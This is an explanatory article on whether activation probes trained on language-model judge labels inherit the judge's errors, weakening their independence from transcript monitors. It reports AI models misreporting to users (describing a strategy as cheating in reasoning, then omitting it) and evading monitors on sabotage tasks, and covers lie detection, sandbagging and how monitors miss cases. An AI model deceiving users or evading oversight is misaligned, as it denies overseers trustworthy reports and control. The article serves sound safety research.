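# Activation probes trained on language-model labels and the errors they inherit

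## Activation probes, transcript monitors and the claim that they are independent

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal states to classify what the model is processing or producing, such as whether a user's request is an attempted cyberattack or whether the model's own answer is a lie. AI developers run probes alongside transcript monitors, which are language models that read another model's visible text and score it for deception or harm. The two detectors may make the same mistakes even though they work from different inputs, because a probe learns from labeled examples, and the labels often come from a language model similar to the monitor. If the probe learns that model's mistakes along with its correct judgments, one detector is less likely to catch what the other misses, and using both adds less protection than their different inputs suggest.

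### From activations to a verdict

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. From the vectors below it, each layer computes a new vector for every token, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. In the middle layers, a token's vector carries information about both the token and the text before it. If the vectors for harmful requests tend to fall in a different region from those for harmless requests, a very simple classifier can separate them.

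The simplest is the linear probe, which researchers train by logistic regression. They collect $N$ transcripts, each with a label $y_i$ that is 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 for a harmless one, run them through the model without changing the model's own weights, and save the activations from one layer. Averaging over the tokens of transcript $i$ gives a single vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries. The probe consists of a weight vector $w$, also with $d$ entries, and one further number $b$. Its score for the transcript is

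$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p_i$ can pass for a probability. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that give the lowest cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

For a transcript with the label 1, the loss is $-\log p_i$, which is about 0.01 when the probe gives a score of 0.99 and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. The loss is therefore largest when the probe confidently disagrees with the label. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is the average of $(p_i - y_i)\,x_i$, so each training step moves $w$ toward the transcripts whose labels exceed their scores and away from those whose scores exceed their labels. The procedure defines "harmful" only through these labels, and a wrong label affects $w$ in the same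 way as a correct one.

Averaging over tokens works badly on long texts. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 in a row are harmful and score 0.9 each while the rest score 0.05, the mean is 0.067, barely above the 0.05 that an entirely harmless prompt would score. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic kept the averaging for training but changed the scoring. They score each token separately, keep a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and take the highest value of that average. In the example, the first five harmful tokens raise the running average from 0.05 to 0.87.

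A very long harmless text, however, offers more chances for a stray peak. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced test prompts of around a million tokens at Google and tried several compromises. One takes a weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Cunningham and colleagues also tried appending a sentence that asks the model whether the text contains harmful biological information, then reading only the activation at the last token. This is still a probe, but it comes close to asking the model for its opinion, as a transcript monitor does. Whatever the method, the developer then picks a threshold, and the probe flags every transcript that scores above it.

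### Transcript monitors, judges and labels

A transcript monitor does not need special training. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use for comparison, a language model receives a fixed prompt describing what to detect, followed by the text to be checked, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's reply. The text may be only the user's request or the whole record of an agent's work. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an example of the latter, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews the sessions of the company's internal coding agents after they end, including their tool use and written reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers.

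A judge is a language model that assigns labels, called judge labels, to transcripts for training or testing a probe. It may or may not be the model that later serves as the transcript monitor. A gold label comes from a source that is trusted more than the judge and not derived from it, such as careful human review or a verified fact about how the transcript arose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) offers something close to an example, since experts in biology and cybersecurity validated the cases on which the company tests its misuse monitoring.

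Researchers commonly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate is the share of honest or harmless cases that a detector flags at its threshold. In a live product, the false positive rate can matter more than the AUROC because nearly all traffic is harmless. A rate of 1% on ten million harmless conversations means 100,000 false alarms. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues use a variant of the AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues give the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks.

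All of these figures depend on the test set's labels. If the same judge labeled both the training and test data, a probe that reproduced all of that judge's labels, including the mistakes, would have a perfect AUROC.

### Why developers run both

A transcript monitor can use only what the monitored model writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, with monitors that had access to different parts of the record. According to OpenAI's summary, monitors with access to the model's reasoning remained effective, while monitors with access only to its actions were much less reliable. In its reasoning on one set of tasks, the model often described a strategy as cheating, then played it down or left it out in its message to the user.

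The written reasoning may not stay informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they concern what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. Even so, OpenAI takes them as a reason to develop auditing methods that go beyond the reasoning text. Activations are an obvious place to look, because the model has to compute them to produce any output and they may hold information that it never writes down.

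Probes also add little computation, since the monitored model has already done most of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites an overhead of 23% for an earlier defense that relied on separate classifier models. Cunningham and colleagues say a probe needs about 0.1% of the main model's computation, a figure they offer as illustrative because the real one is confidential. They also come closest to stating the independence claim outright. When a lightweight first stage passed only suspicious prompts to a strong classifier, the pair sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, which they think is due to "uncorrelated errors". This explanation is a conjecture about false alarms, since the first stage removed harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged. It does not address whether the two stages miss the same harmful prompts.

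Developers now depend on such pairings. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI introduced "activation classifiers" with GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that they are meant to detect cyber abuse. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has decided whether the content is harmful. Astra works the same way. Those systems guard against people who misuse a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that guards against the model itself. It runs activation classifiers on every token produced by models at least as capable as Sol when they have tools, both during internal reinforcement learning training and during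 evaluations. The classifiers escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which examine tool actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

### The inheritance argument

The case against independence has four premises.

1. The labels that train the probe come from a judge.
2. The judge errs systematically, which is to say that its mistakes recur on identifiable kinds of transcript.
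3. The activations carry the pattern of those mistakes, and the probe fits it.
4. The transcript monitor errs on the same cases.

The conclusion is that the probe and the monitor miss cases together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the probe and the monitor each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful transcripts. If the misses are independent, the two detectors should have about 10 misses in common, a joint miss rate of 1%. Now suppose that in 60 of the 1,000 transcripts, an agent destroys data while its messages describe the work as routine cleanup. Suppose also that the judge took such messages at face value and labeled similar training transcripts harmless, and that the monitor makes the same mistake, so both detectors miss all 60. If each detector's other 40 misses fall independently among the remaining 940 transcripts, both will miss about 2 more. The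 joint miss rate is then 6.2%, about six times what independence predicts. Testing each detector separately would not reveal the increase, because each still misses 100 transcripts.

The harm from shared misses depends on how the developer connects the detectors. If either detector can raise the alarm alone, a harmful case escapes only when both miss it, so overlapping misses let more cases through. The first tier of OpenAI's misuse monitoring for Sol works this way. Activation classifiers run beside older topical classifiers, a flag from any of them sends the content to a more capable model, and content that none of them flags goes no further. If the probe is instead a gate in front of the monitor, a case escapes when either detector misses it, so overlap reduces the total. In the invented example, 190 harmful transcripts escape the gated system if the misses are independent and 138 if they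 overlap. The inheritance argument therefore matters most where a developer relies on the probe to catch what the monitor misses, though this is not a reason to want shared mistakes.

Each premise can fail without the others. The first holds when a developer has a language model read transcripts and label them. It does not strictly hold when a language model wrote the examples on request. Cunningham and colleagues trained on some 70,000 prompts that Claude 3.5 models wrote to a specification, half of them requests for help with biological weapons, so the labels seem to come from what the researchers requested and not from a judge's reading of the result. A language model can still introduce errors into such data, because the label is wrong whenever the prompt doesn't match the request. Similarly, when a researcher instructs a model to lie and takes the label from the instruction, no judge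 is involved, but the label is right only if the model complied. The premise also fails for at least part of the Gemini probes' data, because cybersecurity experts labeled the short attack prompts and the harmless prompts that resemble them.

The second premise fails if the judge's mistakes are random, meaning that their probability depends only on the true class of the transcript, because the probe then has no pattern to copy. The third can fail if the mistakes depend on something that the activations do not represent in a form a linear probe can use. It can also fail if the probe is too simple to fit the mislabelled cases and learns a rule closer to the truth than the labels were. In the cleanup example, the activations might represent the destruction of data so strongly that the probe flags it despite the wrong labels. The fourth premise, which concerns only the monitor, can fail if the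 monitor is a newer model or receives the agent's full reasoning where the judge had only the final answer. Such a monitor may detect exactly what the judge missed, and then even a probe that copied the judge faithfully would not fail on the same cases as the monitor.

A probe and a transcript monitor can also miss the same transcripts for reasons unrelated to label errors. Some harmful transcripts are hard for any detector, such as a request in an obscure cipher that neither the monitored model nor the monitor can decode. Two detectors trained on flawless labels would still both miss these. If the probe inherits errors from its labels, we should expect more joint misses than independence would produce, but such an excess does not by itself show that the labels caused it.

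## How language models label probe training data, and how often they are wrong

The argument that probes inherit errors starts with a language model that labels the training data and gets certain kinds of transcript wrong. Language models help produce most probe training data, but labeling is only one of the ways they do so. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) calls the data "almost always synthetic". Developers rarely have many real examples of the behavior they most want to catch, so they ask a language model to write some. A language model may also label existing transcripts, filter or relabel a pool of candidates, or label the test set. These jobs produce different errors, some of which don't involve a wrong label.

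### Four ways into the data

When a language model judge labels existing transcripts, the text is realistic but the label may be wrong. The judge has the same instructions and biases for every transcript, so it is likely to repeat an error on similar text.

A model may instead write transcripts to fit a requested label. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), for example, language models write deceptive and non-deceptive arguments about exam questions, and the request determines each argument's label. Even when the model complies and the label is right, the example may be unrepresentative. A model asked for deception may write something blatant every time, and a probe trained on such examples can miss a subtle omission.

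Checkervarty measured how much a narrow set of training examples can weaken a probe. Four language models wrote up to 590 training conversations from a prompt that contained only a definition and one example. Probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction reached a mean AUROC of 0.71 with this data, compared with 0.98 when trained on data from the test distribution. Much of the shortfall came from kinds of conversation that were missing from the training data. After training on one kind of generated conversation, a probe scored 0.80 on the other kinds for instruction following but 0.98 for high-stakes situations. With real conversations, the figures were 0.59 and 0.87. A generator that keeps writing the same sort of example therefore harms probes for some concepts more than others.

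Filtering with a language model can leave some kinds of examples out of the data entirely. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies why the open language model OLMo 2 complies with some harmful requests when the user adds an innocuous formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Grok 4.1 wrote 8,000 candidate prompts, and GPT-5 mini scored OLMo 2's replies for toxicity. Xiao and Aranguri kept the 150 prompts that produced toxic replies only with the formatting instruction and only after OLMo 2 had trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then averaged the differences in activations between harmful and harmless replies to get a single direction, which is closely related to a linear probe. If there is a kind of harmful reply that GPT-5 mini doesn't score as toxic, prompts that produce only that kind are dropped, and the direction doesn't reflect them.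 When a model relabels examples instead of filtering them, an example whose label it wrongly overrules stays in the data with the wrong label.

Errors in test labels do not change the probe, but they can raise its score when it repeats the judge's mistakes. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, and associates the signal with "judged falsification", which is accurate because the score measures agreement with the judgments. Checkervarty took more precautions for two of three concepts. Two language-model judges had to agree with each conversation's intended label, and a hand check covered 30–40% of the samples. For the third concept, high-stakes situations, the test labels came from GPT-4o alone.

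### GPT-4o in every role

Those high-stakes test sets come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o in all four ways. Its probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and detect conversations where the model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have substantial real-world consequences.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent situations first and write messages for each one in varying tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and its own confidence on the same scale. The researchers discarded messages with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their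 order, and removed the messages it classified most easily, because a word like "emergency" or "trivial" was enough to reveal the label. The synthetic dataset contained about 8,000 examples.

Filtering did not remove the shortcut. In adversarial tests, the probe classified "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, and jokes about serious subjects lowered its scores. Both failures can occur even when every training label is correct, because a probe can learn to rely on a word like "emergency" if it appears mostly in examples of one class.

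For testing, McKenzie and colleagues collected six outside datasets, including medical transcripts and mental-health discussions. They had GPT-4o label the data by the same process and again removed the ambiguous cases. In an online summary, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with these labels 86.7% of the time, but with each other only 77.6% of the time.

The two percentages give a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o was plainly wrong, assuming that they cover the same samples and that 86.7% is the average for a single annotator. With only two possible labels, whenever two annotators disagree, exactly one of them contradicts GPT-4o. The annotators disagree on 22.4% of samples, which accounts for 11.2 points of the average annotator's 13.3% disagreement with GPT-4o. That leaves about 2% of samples on which both annotators contradict it. On these assumptions,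 most of the apparent error comes from samples on which the annotators also disagree with each other. The estimate applies only to the samples left after GPT-4o discarded those it found ambiguous, and it does not show whether the 2% share any recognizable feature.

GPT-4o's labels also make one of the more encouraging results harder to interpret. Training on synthetic data alone gave a mean AUROC of about 0.91. Adding 32 labeled examples from the target dataset raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than Llama-3.3-70B achieved as a prompted monitor. Because GPT-4o labeled both the added examples and the test set, the probe probably learned both what high stakes look like in, for example, medical notes and how GPT-4o labels such notes. Separating the two effects would require labels from another source.

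The same problem affects a result about combining detectors. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the middle of the probe's ranking to a language-model classifier and averaged the two scores. At a given computing budget, the combination did better than either detector alone, even when the classifier was weaker than the probe. They concluded that the two detectors make different types of errors. However, the test cannot detect an error that both detectors share with GPT-4o, because it counts both answers as correct.

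### A GPT-5 judge for lies

Deception is harder to label than high stakes because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues first asked a model a question in a neutral setting and treated its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for instance in a role-play or with a threat of shutdown, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. They asked follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" to test whether the model persisted. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples across twelve settings and eight model families.

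The first labels came from the models' behavior, such as whether performance dropped under pressure, and they proved noisy. For example, the labels for sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's mistaken opinion, counted every change toward the user's opinion as sycophancy. But a hint about that opinion sometimes makes a model change its answer at random, in either direction. Hopkins and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 the cases, along with the available facts about how each arose, and it changed about 25% of the labels. That figure measures how often GPT-5 disagreed with the earlier labels, not how often GPT-5 was wrong, and its decisions often matched the researchers' manual labels better than the originals had. For self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when the message appears to be its own, Hopkins and colleagues report that 46% of labels were unstable under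 this check.

To choose a judge, the researchers compared five language models with one human annotator. The table gives the agreement rates for three of the models and for the majority vote of all five. "Sandbagging" means hiding an ability, and "off-policy" examples come from existing datasets.

| Type of transcript | Number | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
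| Unfaithful reasoning | 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Games | 10 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Factual lies | 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sandbagging | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sycophancy | 10 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Tool use | 5 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Off-policy | 10 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

GPT-5 became the main judge because it had the highest overall agreement, which works out to 53 of 65 transcripts, compared with 51 for GPT-4o. These samples are too small to estimate agreement precisely. For example, seven matches out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. There is no human comparison for self-sycophancy, where the labels were least stable.

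The judges' agreement with one another is more suggestive of shared errors. On games, each of the five judges, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, matched the majority vote at least 95% of the time, but the majority matched the human only 60% of the time. If the judges were wrong, they mostly made the same mistakes, and a transcript monitor from another developer might make them too, as premise 4 supposes. However, each judge's own vote counts toward the majority, and the human may have been wrong instead.

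Hopkins and colleagues then used these labels to train lie detectors. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 language models to answer a question such as "Did you lie?", using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Because these detectors are not activation probes, the study bears directly on the labels but only indirectly on what a probe would learn from them. On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. Learning to spot one form of denied ability helped the detectors spot another, but learning to spot factual lies did not help with role-play.

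The researchers suggest that a detector trained on the unstable sycophancy labels may learn only to detect agreement with the user. It would then reproduce the labeling error, but they did not train a second detector on better labels to test this. They also offer explanations that do not depend on wrong labels. A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, in which case training cannot teach it to report that cause. And as Checkervarty found for instruction following, a detector trained on one kind of example may learn little about another, even when every label is right.

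### Judges measured against people

Larger human checks exist for two other judges, both built on GPT-5 mini. Xiao and Aranguri counted a reply as harmful if their judge scored it above 50 out of 100. One annotator labeled 500 replies without relying on the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 90.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81.

This agreement does not establish how many harmful replies the judge would miss in ordinary use. The sample contained 250 replies that the judge had called harmful and 250 that it had called clean, but the proportions in ordinary use are very different. Suppose the judge calls 7% of replies harmful, roughly the rate it found for OLMo 2 on the prompts that trigger the behavior. It would miss about 71% of harmful replies if all 47 disagreements were harmful replies that it had called clean, and none if all 47 were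 clean replies that it had called harmful. The kappa does not narrow this range, because when the judge's labels are split evenly, chance agreement is 50% however the annotator labels the replies.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, report the two directions separately. Their detector is a nonlinear activation probe, a small neural network that reads a language model's activations and predicts whether the model's answer contains a factual error. GPT-5 mini supplies the labels. They warn that a probe could "learn the judge's idiosyncrasies rather than factual error".

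The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions and answers. The test started with 2,000 answers but excluded 147 that GPT-5 mini had first called wrong and then, on a second look, called right. It marked 83 of 980 correct answers as wrong (8.47%) but only 4 of 873 wrong answers as right (0.46%). The correct answers it marked wrong were typically hedged or incomplete.

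This is good evidence for premise 2, because hedged answers are an identifiable kind of text, but it does not support the fear about joint misses. A probe that copied this judge would raise false alarms on cautious answers and have almost no mislabeled errors to learn from. A judge of deception could easily have the opposite bias. Hopkins and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to prefer "not lie" when a claim lacks support but nothing contradicts it. A lie that leaves no contrary evidence in the record would then tend to enter the training data as honest.

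Having the same model judge an answer twice gives limited protection against labeling errors. Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini judge each answer twice and removed samples whose two judgments conflicted. When only the first judgment used reference answers, this removed up to 24.7% of the samples from one dataset. On long answers judged without references, it removed only 1.4–6.6%. Fujikawa and Sato attribute the lower rate to both judgments drawing on the same internal knowledge, so a gap in that knowledge would affect both. They also caution that the 95.3% agreement does not establish how accurate the labels on long answers are.

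Using a larger model may not reduce errors either. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) used an automated search to write programs for a coding task and select those that a language-model judge scored well. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run scored well but failed hidden tests, compared with 4 of 96 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

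OLMo 2 shows how a judge's errors can cluster on one kind of request and affect what a model learns without its developers noticing. The model was trained on 378,341 pairs of responses, and GPT-4o's grades determined which response in each pair it should prefer. Xiao and Aranguri found pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the other refused. Swapping the preference in the 30,000 pairs most closely associated with the harmful behavior, then retraining, cut the rate of harmful replies from 7.6% to 1.7%. OLMo 2 is a language model, not a probe, and GPT-4o may have been following a rubric that gave harm too little weight.

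### Mistakes and disputed definitions

Some disagreements with a judge would remain even after a more careful reading. In one case that Hopkins and colleagues collected, the model plays a spokesperson for a drug company. Its instructions mention a recall over possible contamination and say that a manager wants to focus on a packaging defect. When a customer asks about the recall, the model blames the packaging. One reader may call this a lie because the true reason was in the model's instructions, while another may say the model was only playing a character. Hopkins and colleagues consider their role-play labels less certain for this reason, and warn that a detector may learn to spot a change of context instead of a lie.

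GPT-5's instructions could lead to the same dispute. They forbid the judge to infer intent, yet they exclude honest mistakes and define omission as deliberately leaving something out. A judge cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight without some view of intent, so two judges could follow the instructions carefully and still label the same transcript differently.

A single human annotator cannot separate mistakes from disputes. Several can, at least roughly: if people agree with one another and contradict the judge, the judge is probably mistaken, and if they divide, the definition is probably unsettled. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, turn this idea into a formula. If people disagree with the reference labels at a rate $h$ and the model does so at a rate $m$, they attribute

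$$\frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

of the model's errors to ambiguity in the task and the rest to the model. They apply it separately to small and large errors on a graded scale. On four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher builds on a student's remark, GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the part attributed to ambiguity changed by less than 1%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that better models make fewer mistakes but do little about ambiguity. This is plausible, but it partly results from the formula. If people disagree with the reference labels 10% of the time and the model's error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the share attributed to ambiguity falls only from 7.5% to 6.7%, whatever caused the improvement.

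A disputed definition can matter as much to a probe as a labeling mistake. A judge that never counts role-play as lying will label every role-play transcript honest, so a developer who does count it will consistently get unwanted labels. The same mismatch can arise without a judge. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that some developers present their probes as deception probes when the training signal effectively makes them lie detectors. One of the eight is trained on simple factual statements labeled true or false. Even if all those labels are correct, the probe may learn nothing from them about a model that deceives by choosing which true things to mention.

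## What counts as an inherited error, and how to measure it

A probe can be wrong about a transcript for many reasons besides a wrong training label, and reading the transcript will not show which reason applies. Whether an error is inherited depends on what the probe would have output if it had been trained on better labels, so a definition of inherited error has to compare two probes.

### Changing only the labels

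Suppose a judge labels a set of training transcripts and a developer trains a probe on them. The developer then trains a second probe with the same architecture and random seed on the same transcripts, but with gold labels. Let $f_J(x)$ be the judge-trained probe's verdict on a new transcript $x$, $f_G(x)$ the gold-trained probe's verdict, and $g(x)$ the gold label. The judge-trained probe's error on $x$ is inherited if

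$$f_J(x) \neq g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_G(x) = g(x).$$

The definition only works once the developer has decided what counts as deception or harm. People who disagree about whether role-play is lying will also disagree about which errors are inherited.

The measurement varies only the labels, because other changes to training also alter a probe's scores. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the activations of Qwen3, an open reasoning model, as it worked on hard mathematics problems. Some of its failed attempts contained a step after which it almost never recovered, while others remained recoverable to the end. One probe, trained on whether the final answer was correct, scored unrecoverable attempts higher than recoverable ones 76% of the time. The other, trained on how often new continuations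 of failed attempts reached a correct answer, did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in their attention, weighting of steps and training schedule, so Subhnil and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the labels alone.

The two probes also need comparable thresholds. If a judge rarely labels transcripts harmful, a probe trained on its labels will give lower scores. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, that probe would miss more harmful transcripts than the gold-trained one, even if both ranked all transcripts in the same order. Setting each probe's threshold to give the same false positive rate on gold-labeled harmless transcripts removes this difference.

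Comparing the probes' overall accuracy can undercount inherited errors, because training on gold labels can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose the judge-trained probe makes 60 errors on 1,000 transcripts and the gold-trained probe makes 50. Training on gold labels may have removed 40 inherited errors and introduced 30 new ones. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) found a similar discrepancy when running trained probes at different batch sizes and numerical precisions. Changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, so Khatri recommends comparing verdicts case by case.

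Khatri also repeated the training run with the same seed and reproduced every accuracy exactly, so whether an error counts as inherited has a clear answer for any one seed. A different seed might still flip cases near the threshold, but Khatri did not test this. The seed should matter little for a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because its loss has a single minimum, but it could matter for a small neural network. A careful study would train each probe with several seeds and count how often it gets each case wrong.

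### Three hard cases

Suppose a harmful request is written in a cipher. If the monitored model cannot decode it, the gold-trained probe misses the request too, so the miss is a case of shared difficulty. If the monitored model can decode the cipher but the judge cannot, the judge labels all such requests harmless, although the activations might separate them well from requests that really are harmless. Gold labels could then have taught the probe to catch the request, so the miss is inherited from the judge.

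A probe may also fail because the text it is used on differs from its training text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on transcripts in more varied styles brought the mean AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles absent from training. If probes trained on the original transcripts with gold labels would have been just as fragile, none of these errors were inherited.

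A probe can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* proposes a probe trained on simple factual answers, each labeled by whether it is true. The training data include questions that instruct the model to give the false answer, so a true answer to one of them disobeys the instruction. Without such examples, the probe might learn to recognize answers that follow instructions, or answers that are likely, rather than true ones.

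If a language model has filtered one kind of harmful reply out of the training data, both probes may miss that kind. Because the definition holds the transcripts fixed, it does not count these misses as inherited, although a language model caused them. To detect them, a developer would have to train another probe on the unfiltered examples.

A judge and a probe can also make the same error by chance, because when there are only two possible labels, any two detectors that are both wrong give the same answer. Suppose the judge mislabels 100 test transcripts and the judge-trained probe makes the same mistake on 70 of them. If the gold-trained probe also gets 25 of those 70 wrong, only the other 45 errors are inherited. Some of those 45 may depend on the seed, and repeating the training with different seeds would show which ones do.

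### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeler

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, described the underlying problem before developers began to use probes in products. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. The predictor must represent the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, but a person who sees only the picture would be fooled.

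The proposed remedy is a "reporter", an additional output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on scenes they understand well enough to answer such questions themselves. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the world into an answer. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions. Both give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. If the diamond is stolen and the camera has been compromised in a way people cannot detect, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

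A probe resembles the reporter, and a judge takes the place of the human labeler. Christiano and colleagues note that if the labeler ever makes a mistake, training favors the simulator because it reproduces the mistake. Suppose 10% of the judge's labels are wrong and the probe is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. A probe that reports the truth does best by giving every correct answer a probability of about 0.9, for an average loss of about 0.33. A probe that predicts each of the judge's labels with 99% confidence, including the wrong ones, has an average loss of about 0.01.

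This comparison holds only if the probe can predict the judge's mistakes. The imagined simulator carries out a person's entire chain of inference, which a linear probe cannot do. The probe can only weight features already in the activations, such as a reassuring tone that tends to mislead the judge.

A probe that learns to predict the labeler can also fail when none of its training labels are wrong. If the judge labels every training transcript correctly, the probe trained on its labels is identical to the one trained on gold labels, and no error is inherited. The probe may still have learned what looks harmful to a reader, and so miss transcripts that would fool one. A monitor that reads transcripts may miss them too. Correct training labels therefore do not guarantee that the probe's errors are independent of the monitor's. The training set also has to include gold-labeled transcripts that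 the judge would get wrong.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it named "Bob". On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could learn to track either one. In middle layers, probes usually still tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 75% of the AUROC difference between untruthful and truthful contexts, even on questions harder than those in training. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's false output instead.

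That is encouraging, because the probes often tracked the truth when the labels fit both the truth and the model's own output. However, a judge's likely belief may be easier or harder to separate from the truth than the model's output was.

Adding a term to the training loss may not solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) instead looks, without using any labels, for a direction in the activations that separates true from false.

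### What a judge-labeled test set conceals

Because a test set labeled by the training judge measures only agreement with that judge, it leaves the probe's true accuracy uncertain. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy, $q$ the share of cases on which the probe agrees with the judge, and $c$ the share on which the judge is wrong and the probe is right. The probe's true accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = a + q - 1 + 2c,$$

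and the share of the judge's errors that it repeats is

$$r = 1 - \frac{c}{1-a}.$$

Xiao and Aranguri measured 90.6% agreement between their judge and a human. If a similar judge is right on 90% of 1,000 cases and a probe agrees with it on 95%, the judge gets 100 cases wrong and the probe disagrees with it on 50. If all 50 disagreements fall on the judge's errors, the probe is right on 950 cases and repeats half of the errors. If none do, it is right on only 850 and repeats every error. The probe scores 95% against the judge's labels either way, so that score shows only that its true accuracy is between 85% and 95% and that it repeats at least half of the judge's errors.

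For a given rate of agreement between probe and judge, a more accurate judge leaves more uncertainty about what share of its errors the probe repeats. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests language models for deception in software development, chose a judge that agreed with final human labels on 94% of 100 responses. If that were its true accuracy, a probe that agreed with it on 95% of cases could repeat anywhere from 17% to all of its errors. If the probe disagrees with the judge at least as often as the judge is wrong, the agreement rate is consistent with the probe repeating any share of the errors, from none to all.

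Gold labels on the test set resolve the uncertainty, because the formula gives $c$ once the probe's true accuracy and its agreement with the labeler are both known. Both are known in the synthetic experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which train models on labels from weaker ones. In the example above, a true accuracy of 91% would mean that $c$ is 3% and that the probe repeats 70% of the judge's errors. Because the 70% includes errors that match through shared difficulty or by chance, it is an upper limit on the share of the judge's errors that the probe inherits.

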